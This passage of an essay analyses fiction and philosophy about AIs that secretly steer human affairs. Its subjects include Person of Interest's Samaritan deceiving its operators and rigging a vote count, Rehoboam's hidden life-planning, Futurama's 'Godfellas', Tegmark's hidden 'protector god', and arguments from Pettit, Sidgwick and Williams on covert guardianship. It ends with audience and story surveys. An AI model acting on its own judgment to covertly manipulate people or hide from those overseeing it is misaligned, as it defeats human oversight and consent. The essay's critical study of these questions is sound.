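| Who can inspect it | Nobody | Operators can see its data, but it can deceive them |
| What it does about individuals | Sends someone to help them one at a time | Uses, tolerates or removes them |
| What it does when a prediction fails | Tries another plan and lets people decide | Changes the facts, or gets rid of the person or the experiment |

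The right to refuse matters most in "Death Benefit" (3.20). The Machine sends the number of a congressman who can help Decima get the surveillance feeds it needs, and the team gradually realises that the Machine may want them to kill him. Finch refuses, and they let the man live. Samaritan goes online soon afterwards. The episode treats their decision with respect, but the consequences for them are severe, and a viewer could reasonably conclude that they should have obeyed.

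Samaritan gives its operators everything it collects, while the Machine gives the government only numbers. In theory this makes Samaritan easier to inspect, but data about citizens doesn't help its operators find out what Samaritan intends, as Control learns from her forged memo. Finch's black-box design keeps officials from misusing the Machine, but it also keeps anyone from finding out early if the Machine goes wrong.

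The Machine's respect for individuals comes from Finch's teaching. In "If-Then-Else" (4.11), Samaritan's gunmen trap the team, and the Machine simulates one escape after another, watching them die in each. Between simulations, it remembers Finch teaching it chess and telling it that real people are not pieces to sacrifice. Its final plan gets most of the team out, but Samaritan captures Shaw. Finch's lesson makes the Machine more reluctant to choose between outcomes in which different friends die, but perhaps it still has to make the kind of calculation he warned it against.

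Samaritan also relies on simulation, putting the captured Shaw through thousands of imaginary escapes to trick her into leading it to the others. In public life, it can avoid error more easily by changing the outcome. Lee correctly forecast how people meant to vote, but Samaritan altered the count and let Lee take the blame.

### The Director and Rehoboam

In *Travelers* (2016–2018), an AI called the Director steers history from a ruined future. It sends people's minds back in time into the bodies of men and women in the present who are moments from their recorded deaths. Friends think the host has had a lucky escape. The Director passes on orders through children, who speak in a flat voice for a few seconds and then carry on as before.

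The Director's agents may neither save nor take a life without instructions, because any change could spoil the plan. The plan goes wrong anyway, and the future remains bleak even after an early mission deflects an asteroid that was supposed to cause much of the later misery. In "17 Minutes", from the second season, enemies kill the main team, and the Director keeps sending new agents into the bodies of doomed skydivers until one prevents the killings. Unlike the Eternals, who calculate a change before making it, the Director can learn from failed attempts, though each one kills another agent. Some people from its own time reject government by a machine and rebel against it in the present.

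A renegade traveller eventually forces the team to confess on video. The FBI learns of the programme and cooperates with the travellers in the third season, but the plan still fails. The Director gives up on this version of history, and the team's leader goes back to 2001 to warn the Director that the programme will fail, which leads it to start a second version. People have learned nothing from the first programme's exposure, because it never happened in their history.

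In the third season of *Westworld* (2020), an AI called Rehoboam plans the lives of individuals. Incite, the company that runs it, is well known, but people do not know that Rehoboam decides which jobs and marriages are open to them. Caleb Nichols, a veteran who works in construction, keeps failing to get a better job. He learns that Rehoboam predicts he will kill himself and therefore rates him a poor investment. Denying him better work and a family makes his suicide more likely, so the prediction coming true would be weak evidence that Rehoboam understands him. Rehoboam classes people it cannot predict as dangerous, and its owner, Engerraund Serac, has many of them locked away or altered.

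In "Genre" (3.05), Dolores, an android who has escaped from a theme park, sends everyone their file, which shows how the system expects them to live and die. Many walk out on their jobs or families, and riots follow. Serac can cite the chaos as proof that people need Rehoboam, while Dolores can answer that they are reacting to what it did to them. The season does not settle who is right. In the finale, Serac turns out to have been repeating Rehoboam's words from an earpiece, and Caleb orders the machine to erase itself even though it forecasts the collapse of civilisation.

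Exposure has a different result in each series. In *Travelers*, a few officials learn that somebody is trying to save the world, and they cooperate. In *Westworld*, people revolt after each of them finds out what the machine has denied them. In *Person of Interest*, the public learns about the first surveillance programme, but a worse one follows.

### Criticism or excuse

Scholars disagree about whether *Person of Interest* criticises surveillance. Grondin (2014), in *Publicizing the US National Security State through Entertainment*, thinks the show's dystopia can support a critique of a state that violates its citizens' privacy. He notes that the show almost anticipated PRISM, the American surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. He also warns that entertainment about national security can advertise it.

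In *The Discourse of Fear in American TV Fiction*, Fernández Morales and Menéndez Menéndez (2016) find only timid criticism in the first four seasons. The series shows corrupt police and illegal detention, but its heroes never consider political action, and nearly everyone else is helpless. Among the people whose numbers come up, they count 16 victims and 7 aggressors in the first season, and 20 victims and one perpetrator in the third. The twist about Vigilance strengthens their case, because the one organised movement against surveillance turns out to be a tool of the villains.

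Trapero-Llobera (2020), in *Tales from the cyborg society*, takes the opposite view. She reads the series as a warning that total surveillance leads to totalitarian rule by a machine, and argues that such stories make audiences more aware and more able to act. Rhee similarly thinks the series teaches citizens to control their own data and not to trust machines blindly. Both interpret the plot without showing what viewers learned from it.

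The disagreement depends partly on which machine a critic has in mind. Samaritan is plainly a warning, but the Machine grows more lovable as the series goes on. In MediaCommons' *Terror TV and Person of Interest*, a scholar who had called the show's view of surveillance anything but sanguine reconsiders after watching the final season. In the last episodes, the Machine takes on Root's appearance and talks movingly about sacrifice. The essay objects that this sentiment makes automated security look benevolent.

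Nolan said the series was meant to raise questions and called the charge that it excuses surveillance ridiculous. In the same interview, though, he said it assumes that a surveillance system could do good in the right hands. PopMatters identifies a related assumption, that terrorists would have struck the United States repeatedly without the Machine. The series treats this as given, so it never really addresses whether the Machine was needed.

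It also makes the Machine far too accurate. A character says early on that somebody is killed in New York every 18 hours, which comes to about 490 killings a year. If a real system caught every one of them but also wrongly flagged one resident in 10,000 each year, it would raise 800 false alarms in a city of eight million, and most of the strangers Reese followed would be in no danger and planning no harm. The series shows this only when the Machine is damaged, in "SNAFU" (5.02), where it gives out bad numbers and mistakes its own friends for threats. In nearly every other episode somebody is about to die, so the audience seldom sees how the surveillance harms people who have nothing to do with any crime.

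## How much a hidden protector should do

Most of the machines in these stories intervene as often as they can without being caught. The 2002 *Futurama* episode "Godfellas" is about how much they should do. Its writer, Ken Keeler, pitched a story in which the robot Bender gets lost in space and a tiny civilisation takes him for God. In Cracked's *An Oral History of ‘Godfellas,’ the Most Philosophical ‘Futurama’ Episode Ever*, Keeler recalls that someone then suggested Bender should "meet God". David X. Cohen, another of the show's writers, felt that this made the pitch into an episode, and said it should address the question "What should a god do?"

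### Bender tries both answers

Bender is napping in a torpedo tube when his friend Fry fires the tube at some space pirates. As he drifts out of reach, he hits an asteroid, and its inhabitants, the Shrimpkins, settle on his chest and worship him. He picks a prophet, Malachi, and gives one commandment, that God needs booze. According to The Infosphere's *Godfellas*, building the brewery maims many Shrimpkins, its fumes kill others, and the liquor trade attracts organised crime. Bender's tear of pity causes a flood. He saves Malachi's son from it, and then all the Shrimpkins want miracles.

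Bender does his best to answer prayers. When farmers pray for sun, he burns down their field, and when he tries to blow out the fire, he blows many of them into space. When a village prays for wealth, he drops a coin on it. Another colony has grown up on his back, where he cannot hear its prayers, and its members stop believing in him. Malachi begs him to act against them, but Bender refuses because he makes things worse every time he interferes. The two colonies then destroy each other with nuclear weapons powered by his reactor. Malachi's son dies hugging him in the hope that he will save them. TV Tropes' *Futurama S3 E20* points out that Bender's eyes follow the falling bomb, so he sees it coming.

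Alone again, Bender meets a galaxy that signals in binary code. He suggests that it may be the remains of a computerised space probe that collided with God, and it says this is probable. Keeler says the writers wanted a mechanistic explanation because the Second Coming has already happened in the world of the show. The galaxy tells Bender that a god has to use a light touch, because people become dependent if it does too much and lose hope if it does nothing.

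This only loosely explains what went wrong. Bender's miracles kill people mostly because he is enormous and clumsy. A more skilful god could have given the farmers sunshine without setting fire to anything, and they might have become dependent on it, but they would have been alive. The colony on his back loses its faith and builds bombs, which isn't quite despair. The war starts because Bender openly helped one group and ignored the other, a cause the entity never mentions.

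Still, the episode poses a real trade-off. Visible help makes people dependent and gives them something to fight over, while a protector that never helps leaves them without hope when they face a problem they can't solve. Hidden help may avoid both harms, but the protector gets no credit and nobody can hold it to account.

The jokes illustrate the second drawback. The entity compares a god to a safecracker or a pickpocket. Bender adds a man who burns down a bar for the insurance money, and the entity agrees, as long as the fire looks like an electrical fault. John DiMaggio, who voices Bender, admires the exchange because it lets Bender understand God through a crime. But a pickpocket uses a light touch so that the victim won't call the police, and the same skill would serve a benefactor and a thief equally well.

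When Bender asks the entity whether what he did was wrong, it replies that right and wrong are just words and that what matters is what you do. Keeler says the line sounds meaningful but isn't, because the entity has missed the point of the question. The episode's most famous line, which Cohen wrote, has a similar weakness: "When you do things right, people won't be sure you've done anything at all." People would be just as unsure if a god did nothing, or did something terrible with enough care.

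### Who lets the monks out

Fry and his colleague Leela search for Bender from a monastery in the Himalayas, where monks look for God with a radio telescope. The monks refuse to share it, so Leela locks them in the laundry room. After three days Fry gives up. As he walks away, he wishes aloud that he had Bender back, and the telescope, which happens to be pointing at the entity, transmits his words. The entity straps a parachute to Bender and throws him to Earth, where he lands in front of his friends. Leela calls it "by a wide margin the least likely thing that has ever happened".

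The entity hardly follows its own advice here. It answers a spoken wish almost at once, and Bender knows exactly who threw him.

Then they remember the monks, who have begun to eat their shoes. Fry wonders whether they need to go back, since the monks' God might free them. Bender, who has just met a god, tells him not to rely on one and insists that all three return. The entity, watching from space, chuckles and repeats its maxim.

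TV Tropes credits the entity with the rescue, because Bender acts of his own free will but only after talking to it. That may be right, but Bender may have gone back anyway, because the deaths of the Shrimpkins had taught him what happens when everyone waits for a god. The episode would look the same in either case, so the ending is poor evidence that a light touch works. It better supports Bender's view that whoever is best placed to help should do so. If the others had trusted in hidden help, as Fry was ready to do, the monks would have stayed in the laundry room.

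The ending also doesn't show how a light touch could have saved the Shrimpkins. The A.V. Club's *Futurama*, a review of the episode, takes the entity to mean that a god should keep people in doubt so that they don't rely on its help the next time. But the colony on Bender's back already doubted him, and it still went to war. A defender of the entity could answer that the problem was unequal evidence, since one colony could talk to its god and the other couldn't, and that nobody would have been certain enough to impose a belief if everyone had been equally unsure. Equal doubt might have helped, although people on Earth have fought over gods that none of them had seen.

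### Tegmark's protector god

The physicist Max Tegmark (2017) treats the same idea more seriously in *Life 3.0*, which describes a range of futures that might follow the invention of superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human. In one of them, a practically all-knowing and all-powerful AI called the *protector god* maximises human happiness, but only in ways that let people feel in control of their own destiny. It hides so well that many people doubt it exists.

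It differs from two other AIs in the book mainly in what it wants and in how much people know.

| | Aim | What people know | What it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protector god | Happiness, including a sense of meaning and purpose | Many doubt that it exists | Some suffering that it could prevent |
| Benevolent dictator | Happiness, especially safety, comfort and pleasure | Everybody knows that it rules | Only what its strict rules permit |
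| Gatekeeper | Stop anyone from building another superintelligence | Its sabotage may go almost unnoticed | Anything else, including human extinction |

*AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017), a summary of the book's futures, adds that most people under the dictator approve of it. They know who rules them, so they can at least say that they approve, or complain.

Tegmark says the protector would work through "nudges or miracles" too small to notice. A protector watching Germany before the Second World War, for example, could have worked out what Hitler was planning and given him a fatal stroke. It could avert an accidental nuclear war in a way that people would dismiss as luck, or give someone an idea for a useful technology while they slept. People wouldn't notice these interventions, but they are not otherwise small. The first is an assassination, the second might save billions of lives,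 and the third gives an inventor credit for the protector's idea and a false belief about where it came from.

Tegmark thinks many people would like this future because it resembles what followers of monotheistic religions believe in or hope for. Some believers might object that the machine is trying to outdo their God, or is spoiling a divine plan in which people are supposed to do good by choice.

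He also thinks people would benefit less from technology under a hidden protector than under a benevolent dictator. The dictator can use everything it invents for people's benefit, whereas the protector can pass on only what humans can understand and reinvent with the help of hints. The protector may even slow human science so that people never become able to detect it. Staying hidden would then conflict directly with people's welfare, because an instrument that could find a tumour early might also reveal the protector.

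### The suffering that secrecy requires

The other main drawback Tegmark identifies is that the protector must allow some preventable suffering, since preventing all of it would reveal its existence. He compares this to the film *The Imitation Game*, in which British codebreakers learn of German submarine attacks in advance but act on only some of them, so that the Germans won't realise their code is broken.

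He notes the likeness to the problem of evil in theology, which asks why a good and all-powerful God allows suffering. Applied to a protector, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A good protector prevents terrible suffering if it can, unless this would cost something more important.
2. Terrible suffering happens that a hidden protector could have prevented.
3. So either something more important was at stake, or the protector was not good.

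Many theologians argue that human freedom is more important than preventing suffering. Tegmark's protector, by contrast, hides only because it thinks people are happier overall if they *perceive* themselves as free. If it lets a child die to stay hidden, it sacrifices the child so that other people can feel in control.

The excuse also gets weaker as the protector gets more capable. In the Second World War the Allies sometimes sent a reconnaissance plane to find a convoy they already knew about, so that the enemy would blame the plane for the attack that followed and not suspect that its messages were being read. A machine that can make a murder look like a stroke should be able to invent a cover story for almost any single rescue.

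A long series of rescues is harder to hide. Suppose a country averages 1,000 fatal accidents a year, all independent of one another. Chance typically moves the yearly total by about 30, and a protector that prevents 50 accidents a year will probably escape notice in any one year. After ten years it will have prevented 500 of an expected 10,000, while chance typically moves the ten-year total by only about 100, and a statistician would start looking for a cause.

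But the statistician needs to know the normal rate. If the protector had been at work since before anyone kept records, people would think the lower rate was normal, and it could have prevented far more than 50 deaths a year. So secrecy is a better excuse for doing so little if the protector is a machine switched on recently than if it is an entity as old as a galaxy. Even the recent machine could reduce accidents gradually, while the roads were getting safer anyway.

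Disease and natural disaster are the hardest cases in theology too. Dainton argues in *Natural Evil* that human choices may account for evils such as murder and torture, but that an all-powerful God could surely have designed a world with far less pointless suffering. A hidden protector has little excuse for allowing some natural evils, because it could prevent them without being noticed. For example, if it stopped a new virus from infecting anyone, nobody would know that an epidemic had been prevented.

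### Better results and the feeling of control

The usual case for a hidden protector is that it would do more good than the alternatives:

1. It is right to do whatever has the best results.
2. Helping in secret sometimes has better results than helping openly or not helping.
3. So it is sometimes right to help in secret.

The second premise is plausible for single cases, such as averting a nuclear war, but much harder to establish for a whole policy. The Culture's Minds at least claim to have statistics on their interventions, whereas a protector whose successes look like luck leaves no record that anyone else can examine. People would have to trust its estimate of what would have happened without it.

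The first premise leaves out who brings about the results. Tegmark's protector tries to meet this objection by giving people a sense of control, on the assumption that control matters mainly because of how it makes them feel. If Susan Calvin was right that humanity never had any real control, that feeling may be the only thing a protector can preserve.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an "experience machine" that could give someone any experience they liked, such as writing a great novel, while they floated in a tank. Many people say they would refuse to plug in because they want to actually write the novel, which suggests that people want more than the feeling of doing things.

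Tegmark's protector can reply that its people do write their novels. It lets them make most of their own decisions and steps in only when something terrible is about to happen, as a lifeguard lets people swim. This is a good answer for private life but a weaker one for politics. If a nation negotiates its way out of a war that the protector would have stopped anyway, the negotiators were wrong to think that peace depended on them. Unlike real control, the feeling of control also gives people no way to correct the protector when it makes a mistake.

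### The kind master

The objection to kind masters has a long history in republicanism, a tradition of political thought that dates back to ancient Rome and is unrelated to the American party. Its best-known living defender is the philosopher Philip Pettit, whose *Domination and Subordination* (2026) defines domination as being subject to another agent's power to interfere in one's choices more or less at will. Interference includes removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, or deceiving someone about it. Pettit gives the example of an employer who could fire a worker for speaking about politics but chooses not to. The worker is not free, because he or she speaks only with the employer's permission. Pettit told Persuasion that the Romans made the point with the image of a slave whose master is kindly and gentle.

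Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies this to a superintelligence that wishes people well. In his view it would make them its pets, and the pets of kind owners are still pets. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, a reply to Sparrow, sets out the argument in steps:

1. We should want to be free.
2. If so, we should not want anything to dominate us.
3. If so, we should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.
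4. So we should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

Sparrow argues that power is compatible with freedom only if the people subject to it can contest its decisions and, in the last resort, overthrow it. This is a reply to the objection, against the third step, that a machine that always acts in people's interests does not really interfere at will. People probably could not overthrow any superintelligence, and if it is hidden, they cannot contest its decisions either, because they don't know that anyone made them.

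Hiding also defeats Sparrow's version of Pettit's "eyeball test", which people pass if they can look one another in the eye without reason for fear or deference. Sparrow treats the test as a guide to whether people feel dominated, and assumes that these feelings are usually correct. Under a hidden protector, people would feel free and be wrong. Pettit's own version still works because it depends on whether people have good *reason* to be afraid, whatever they feel. He holds that someone can be dominated without knowing it. A person who learns years later that somebody had such power over them will realise that they were not fully free at the time.

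The philosopher Niko Kolodny would probably object less. As Pettit reports his view, the more serious evil is subordination, or standing beneath another person in a hierarchy. This requires a real relationship between human beings, and the weaker party must in some way register the other's superior power. A machine that nobody has noticed could not subordinate anyone in this sense. Kolodny accepts that something may be wrong with being subject to an alien power, but he considers it less obviously objectionable.

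The disagreement depends on whether power can wrong people who never feel it. Pettit's case of the later discovery gives some reason to think it can, since the person who finds out learns that they had already been wronged. The case does not show how serious the wrong is, and someone the protector had saved from a nuclear war might forgive it quickly.

Luck raises another objection, that if Sparrow's argument works, it also shows that we should not want God to exist, because God could interfere in anyone's choices and nobody could overthrow him. Luck thinks many people who value freedom will reject that conclusion. He therefore proposes a different first premise, that we should want to be free, but not so free that nothing could dominate us for the right reasons. He calls this being *optimally* free.

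Luck supports the change with two imaginary futures. In both, humanity has become decadent and fearful because of technology, and decides to attack any alien civilisation that might threaten its luxury. In the first, a superintelligence that cannot act against human interests lets this happen, while in the second, one that can act against them stops it. Luck thinks the second future is plainly better, even though its machine dominates people.

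Most readers will agree with Luck, but the machine in his example is protecting the aliens. Stopping people from attacking others is easier to justify than managing their lives for their own good, and Tegmark's protector does both. Luck's other comparison, with parents, fits the second task better. He cites Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should have some power to dominate their children, because removing it would deprive the children of care and intimacy. But grown children can tell their parents what they got wrong, which people can't do with a protector that stays hidden for ever.

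The comparison with God is also limited because Luck defines God as perfectly good, so a believer has no need to check God's goodness. Nobody can make a machine good by definition, and Luck has little confidence that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to dominate us.

### Whether the protector could defend itself in public

A ruler who intended no harm might still have to pass a test of openness. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls required that the basic principles of a just society be ones that its members could all know and accept. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein adapted the idea in *Nudge* (2008), their book on influencing choices without removing any options, for example by enrolling workers in a pension unless they opt out. They say a government should not adopt a policy that it would be unable or unwilling to defend to its own citizens.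 On this ground they reject subliminal advertising even for good causes, since people cannot monitor an influence they cannot see. (Some AI developers' rules on manipulation apply a similar test.)

Against the hidden protector, the argument is that it could not defend its policy in public without revealing itself, which would end the policy.

But a protector may be able to announce its policy without announcing each act that falls under it. Citizens can know that the police use undercover officers, and can vote on the rules, without knowing who the officers are. A protector could likewise tell everyone that it exists, ask for their consent, and then decline to say which pieces of luck were its work. That would be enough for the entity in "Godfellas", which needs people only to be unsure what it has done.

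Consent seems the most promising defense of hidden help, but asking for it would bring back some of the problems that secrecy was meant to avoid. Governments that expected the protector to prevent every nuclear war might take more risks, and people would feel less in control. People would also need a way to withdraw their consent, and someone trustworthy would have to inspect the secret record and tell them whether they should, which would make the protector accountable somewhat as a public official is.

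The protector might skip the announcement and argue that people *would* agree if it explained itself. Thaler and Sunstein's wording seems to allow this because it concerns what a government could defend, but a protector that only imagines the public debate also decides its outcome.

### Secret morality

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick did not think a right act had to pass any such test. As a utilitarian, he judged acts by how much happiness they produced overall. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), he reasoned that an act that does good in secret can do harm if others find out and copy it, so it may be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do or recommend openly. He saw that most people would find this doctrine shocking and that it would do harm if it spread. He therefore concluded that the doctrine itself should stay more or less secret.

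Calvin's explanation of why the Machines stay silent is very close to this.

Bernard Williams, a twentieth-century critic of utilitarianism, called Sidgwick's view "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors. Under this view, a few people know the real reasons for the rules and manage the majority for the majority's own good. Williams thought that openness between people mattered in itself, and that an ethical theory had gone wrong if it could work only when kept secret from the people who lived under it. The gap between the few and the majority is wider in the machine stories, because colonial subjects at least knew who governed them and could resist.

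In *Secrecy in Consequentialism* (2010), Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defend Sidgwick, arguing that anyone who judges acts by their results has to accept that secrecy will sometimes make an act right. Their view also helps explain why justified secret acts can still trouble us, since it may be useful for people to disapprove of such acts in general. Their defence poses some difficulty for Williams. If a single secret act would save a city, and no one would ever find out, someone who refuses on principle has to explain why openness matters more than saving the city.

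Acting in a rare emergency is very different from permanent guardianship, though. People can seldom rely on perfect secrecy, so in practice Sidgwick's doctrine permits them little. A superintelligent machine might have that secrecy almost every time, and the exception would become its normal practice. It would also lose the help of anyone who might have noticed its mistakes. Bender, by contrast, had Malachi, who told him when a miracle had gone wrong.

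A protector that accepted Sidgwick's last step would have good reason to condemn secret protection in public. People who heard a machine condemn the practice would therefore learn nothing about whether that machine was secretly protecting them.

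## What surveys of stories and audiences show

The main works discussed so far all contain hidden steering, so they can't show how common it is among stories about AI. Several researchers have sorted large numbers of works by theme or type of machine, but none counted hidden steering separately, so its frequency is unknown.

### Four hopes and four fears

Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, surveyed 300 fictional and non-fictional works and sorted what people imagine AI will do into four hopes, each paired with a fear:

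- People hope to live much longer (immortality) and fear losing their identity in the process (inhumanity).
- They hope for a life without work (ease) and fear becoming redundant (obsolescence).
- They hope that machines will fulfil their desires (gratification) and fear that people will stop needing one another (alienation).
- They hope that AI will give them power over others (dominance) and fear that it will turn against them (uprising).

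Roughly speaking, the hope in each pair lasts as long as people control the machine, and the fear comes true when they lose control.

Hidden steering fits this scheme badly because the people being steered have lost control without noticing. The category that suits "Maneki Neko" depends on which character the reader follows. Tsuyoshi enjoys gifts from strangers and a network that looks after his family, which belongs under ease or gratification, while Louise, whom the same network harasses, is living through something closer to an uprising.

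### Machines that resemble infrastructure

In *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022) classified 115 fictional AI systems from works published between 1912 and 2019. Six Japanese critics and a writer helped them choose the systems, favouring influential or unusual ones. The team scored each system on features such as friendliness, consciousness, ability to learn, human shape and connection to a network. They then used cluster analysis, a statistical method that groups similar cases, and found four types.

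The largest group contains 46 human-like characters. Another 26 are "buddies" that work alongside people, such as HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and 18 are simple, inflexible machines. The remaining 25 resemble infrastructure more than a person. Nearly all of these run through networks, and their most common job is managing facilities. They include Skynet and the AI Wintermute, which in William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984) manipulates a crew of criminals into freeing it.

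ELOPe and Samaritan would probably belong in the infrastructure category. But that category is based on how a machine is built and connected, regardless of whether people know what it is doing, so it also includes Skynet, which acts openly. Osawa and colleagues recorded 20 facts about each machine, none about secrecy. R. Daneel Olivaw, who passes for a human, would probably be grouped with the human-like characters, along with robots that do housework.

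The dates in the sample show how easily a survey can miss a steering machine. The oldest infrastructure AI in the sample comes from Shin'ichi Hoshi's "Voice Net" (1970), in which an AI works through the telephone system. Osawa and colleagues infer that the type mostly appeared after computers and telecommunications had developed. But Asimov's Machines were already running the world economy in a 1950 story, so they must be either missing from the sample or in another group. The sample does include robots from *I, Robot*, but as examples of human-like characters.

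The infrastructure machines average 0.82 for friendliness on a scale from 0 to 1, almost the same as the human-like characters and well above the other two groups. These differences are not statistically significant, but the scores do not suggest that writers usually make networked machines hostile.

Satoshi Hase's *Beatless* is the novel in the study that comes closest to hidden steering. In it, AI systems monitor and predict what people do, and human-like machines influence people through social cues such as gender. Osawa and colleagues recommend the book for discussing the ethics of persuasive technology. But Hase co-wrote the study, so its attention to his novel is weak evidence of how typical the plot is. The sample is also skewed towards Japan and the United States, which supplied 107 of the 115 machines, while Britain, Banks's country, supplied three.

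### Larger and newer counts

Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind and Princeton University, assembled a much larger collection in *SciFi-Benchmark*. They used a language model, an AI system trained to predict and produce text, to list works in which an AI or robot makes an ethical or unethical decision and to recall the key moments in each. The collection covers 824 works, including 95 scientific books. On a small set of questions that human volunteers had judged, the fictional machines' decisions agreed with human values only 21.2 per cent of the time.

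Secrecy comes up in the questions. In one, HAL's first duty is to keep the mission's purpose from the crew, and it has just killed one of the two people who suspected it of hiding something. But HAL is keeping a secret from a small crew, which is very different from steering a society.

The method also depends on the model's memory, since nobody processed the original works. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that the model got the plot of *The Terminator* wrong. It said Skynet launches its missiles to preserve the future of the planet, but in the film Skynet sees humans as a threat to itself. They reasonably argue that such errors matter little when the aim is to test how AI models handle dilemmas. The errors would matter a great deal in a count of machines that steer history, because this one turns a machine defending itself into one trying to protect the planet.

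Other surveys classify fictional AI by features that don't depend on whether it steers events secretly. Stat Significant's *How Often is AI Depicted in Movies*, an analysis of plot summaries, finds that AI on screen is a villain about half the time, and that this share has stayed constant for seventy years. Byerley and Calvin would disagree about whether the Machines are villains. The University of Tsukuba's *Human-AI Relationships in Fiction*, a January 2026 research summary, describes roles that range from simple tools to autonomous agents with their own goals. The staff at Avogadro still see ELOPe as a simple tool long after it has become an autonomous agent.

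*Imagining AI futures in mainstream cinema*, a study of nine widely seen films, associates rebellious AI with high levels of violence. It associates coexistence with AI that cares for people or manages things. An AI that secretly steers history may fit both descriptions, managing people kindly while pursuing a plan that nobody authorised.

To estimate how common these stories are, researchers would have to draw works at random from a defined list, such as all science fiction films released in a certain period, and check each for a machine that secretly steers history. If they checked 300 works and found none, they could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 per cent of the works on the list had such a plot. A collection of works that experts or language models picked as interesting cannot support such an estimate, however large it is.

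### Why counts may miss hidden steering

Small interventions are hard to film. For *Untold AI* (2018), Chris Noessel, who writes about interfaces in science fiction, listed about 120 films and television series with AI in them. He worked out what lesson an audience might take from each, then compared the lessons with recommendations in manifestos and books about AI. Of the 49 recommendations, 27 matched none of the lessons. In *Untold AI video*, Noessel suggests that some are missing because they make poor drama. A film about monitoring an AI, for example, has to explain both the AI and the monitor without boring the audience.

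Hidden steering has a similar problem, because a film must reveal that a seemingly ordinary event, such as the arrival of an altered email, was not ordinary. Kritzer's narrator can explain in a sentence why it showed someone an advertisement, but a film would need a voice-over or a character who works it out. A long series has more time for such explanations. One such series, *Person of Interest*, came first in Noessel's ranking of works that match experts' concerns, which also took critics' ratings into account.

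One of the untold stories Noessel suggests to writers is close to hidden steering. In it, a hugely popular show about stupid robots persuades everyone that the dangers of AI are a joke, while an AI begins to take over. Even this brief sketch includes a reporter who dies mysteriously while trying to meet the show's author. Without her, the audience would have little sign that anything was wrong.

Survey results also depend on how researchers choose and count stories. Noessel gave each of five *Terminator* films its own entry but all five seasons of *Person of Interest* only one, a bias he acknowledges. He left out *Futurama* because he mostly avoided comedies. His survey also omits *Travelers*, which was still running at the time.

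Surveys may put some of these stories in the wrong category. A plot summary usually gives most space to the climax, and by then many of the machines have stopped hiding. Someone classifying the film *I, Robot* would probably remember robots attacking people in the street and file it under uprising, even though its AI, VIKI, first tries to pass off an attack on the detective Spooner as an accident. If neither the characters nor the reader ever found the machine out, there would be no plot to classify.

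Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022), in *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, asked leading scholars which stories about AI are missing. The scholars said that the dominant stories swing between threat and a short-sighted faith in technical solutions, and leave out the technology's everyday realities. A search engine quietly ranking one result above another is one such reality, and Kritzer turns it into a story only by making the engine conscious and fond of cats.

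In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a more general distortion, which he called "good-story bias". He reasoned that if people's sense of which futures are realistic comes from films and novels, they will overestimate the probability of futures that make good stories. His example is a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct, with no warning and nobody to take its place. Few people would enjoy watching it, though such an extinction may be much more probable than heroes defeating an army of robots. He concluded that anyone who suspects this bias should give more credence to boring possibilities and less to dramatic ones.

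Good-story bias discourages writers from depicting hidden steering, because the acts themselves are dull, but it favors stories in which someone discovers that a secret power is behind everything, because that makes an excellent plot. Fiction should therefore overrepresent machines that are exposed relative to those that stay hidden.

None of this makes real hidden steering more likely. When a canal is two months late, Bostrom's advice favours the boring explanation that an engineer got his figures wrong over the idea that a computer delayed it on purpose. To argue that machines must be steering us because so few films show it would be to use the bias to support a very dramatic hypothesis.

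### What the British public recognised

*Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) reports a survey of an online panel of 1,078 people, weighted to represent the population of the United Kingdom. Only respondents who had heard of AI were asked about the eight hopes and fears. They rated their feelings about each one, and how likely it was to come true, on ten-point scales. In the table, the three highest points count as "excited" or "likely" and the three lowest as "concerned".

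| Narrative | What AI might do | Had heard it | Excited | Concerned | Likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obsolescence | Make people over-reliant and replace them in jobs and relationships | 55% | 8% | 51% | 35% |
| Ease | Take over more daily tasks | 53% | 29% | 13% | 48% |
| Uprising | Let computers become more powerful than people | 44% | 7% | 45% | 30% |
| Dominance | Strengthen the military with smarter weapons | 30% | 17% | 34% | 42% |
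| Alienation | Make people prefer its company to that of humans | 20% | 8% | 51% | 18% |
| Immortality | Transform medicine so that people could live for ever | 19% | 25% | 21% | 19% |
| Gratification | Become the perfect friend | 16% | 11% | 30% | 18% |
| Inhumanity | Enhance bodies until people are more machine than human | 13% | 8% | 38% | 12% |

None of the statements mentions secret influence. The statement for uprising comes closest, but it is only about power, and a hidden protector would be more powerful than people, as Skynet is. The 45 per cent who were concerned may have been thinking of killer robots, secret control or nothing specific.

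The answers about the perfect friend may be better evidence of how people would receive a kindly machine. Respondents considered an AI that is always ready to listen and to meet people's every desire, and almost three times as many were concerned as excited. People may well be wary of a protector too, even if they hear only good things about it. But some respondents may have disliked only the idea of a machine replacing their friends, which a hidden protector would not do.

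The survey also does not show that fiction caused these fears. When 622 respondents described AI in their own words, only 14 mentioned fiction, and the works they named were all films or television series. Cave and colleagues considered 14 mentions too few to draw conclusions from and recommended asking people directly where their ideas came from.

About 62 per cent disagreed that they could influence how AI develops. Many blamed companies or governments, or thought that nobody could stop the technology. One asked, "How does the average person influence the future at all". Susan Calvin likewise thought humanity had never had a say in its future, but these respondents were complaining about institutions they could name. The survey predates ChatGPT, so its figures are a poor guide to what the British public thinks now.

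### The poll on Tegmark's twelve futures

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that Max Tegmark co-founded, ran a poll asking readers which of the twelve futures in *Life 3.0* they preferred (Tegmark, 2017, *Superintelligence survey*). One was the protector god, an AI that secretly looks after people while letting them feel in control. The institute posted results from the first 14,866 people and promised regular updates, so any share for the protector god covered only those who had answered by then.

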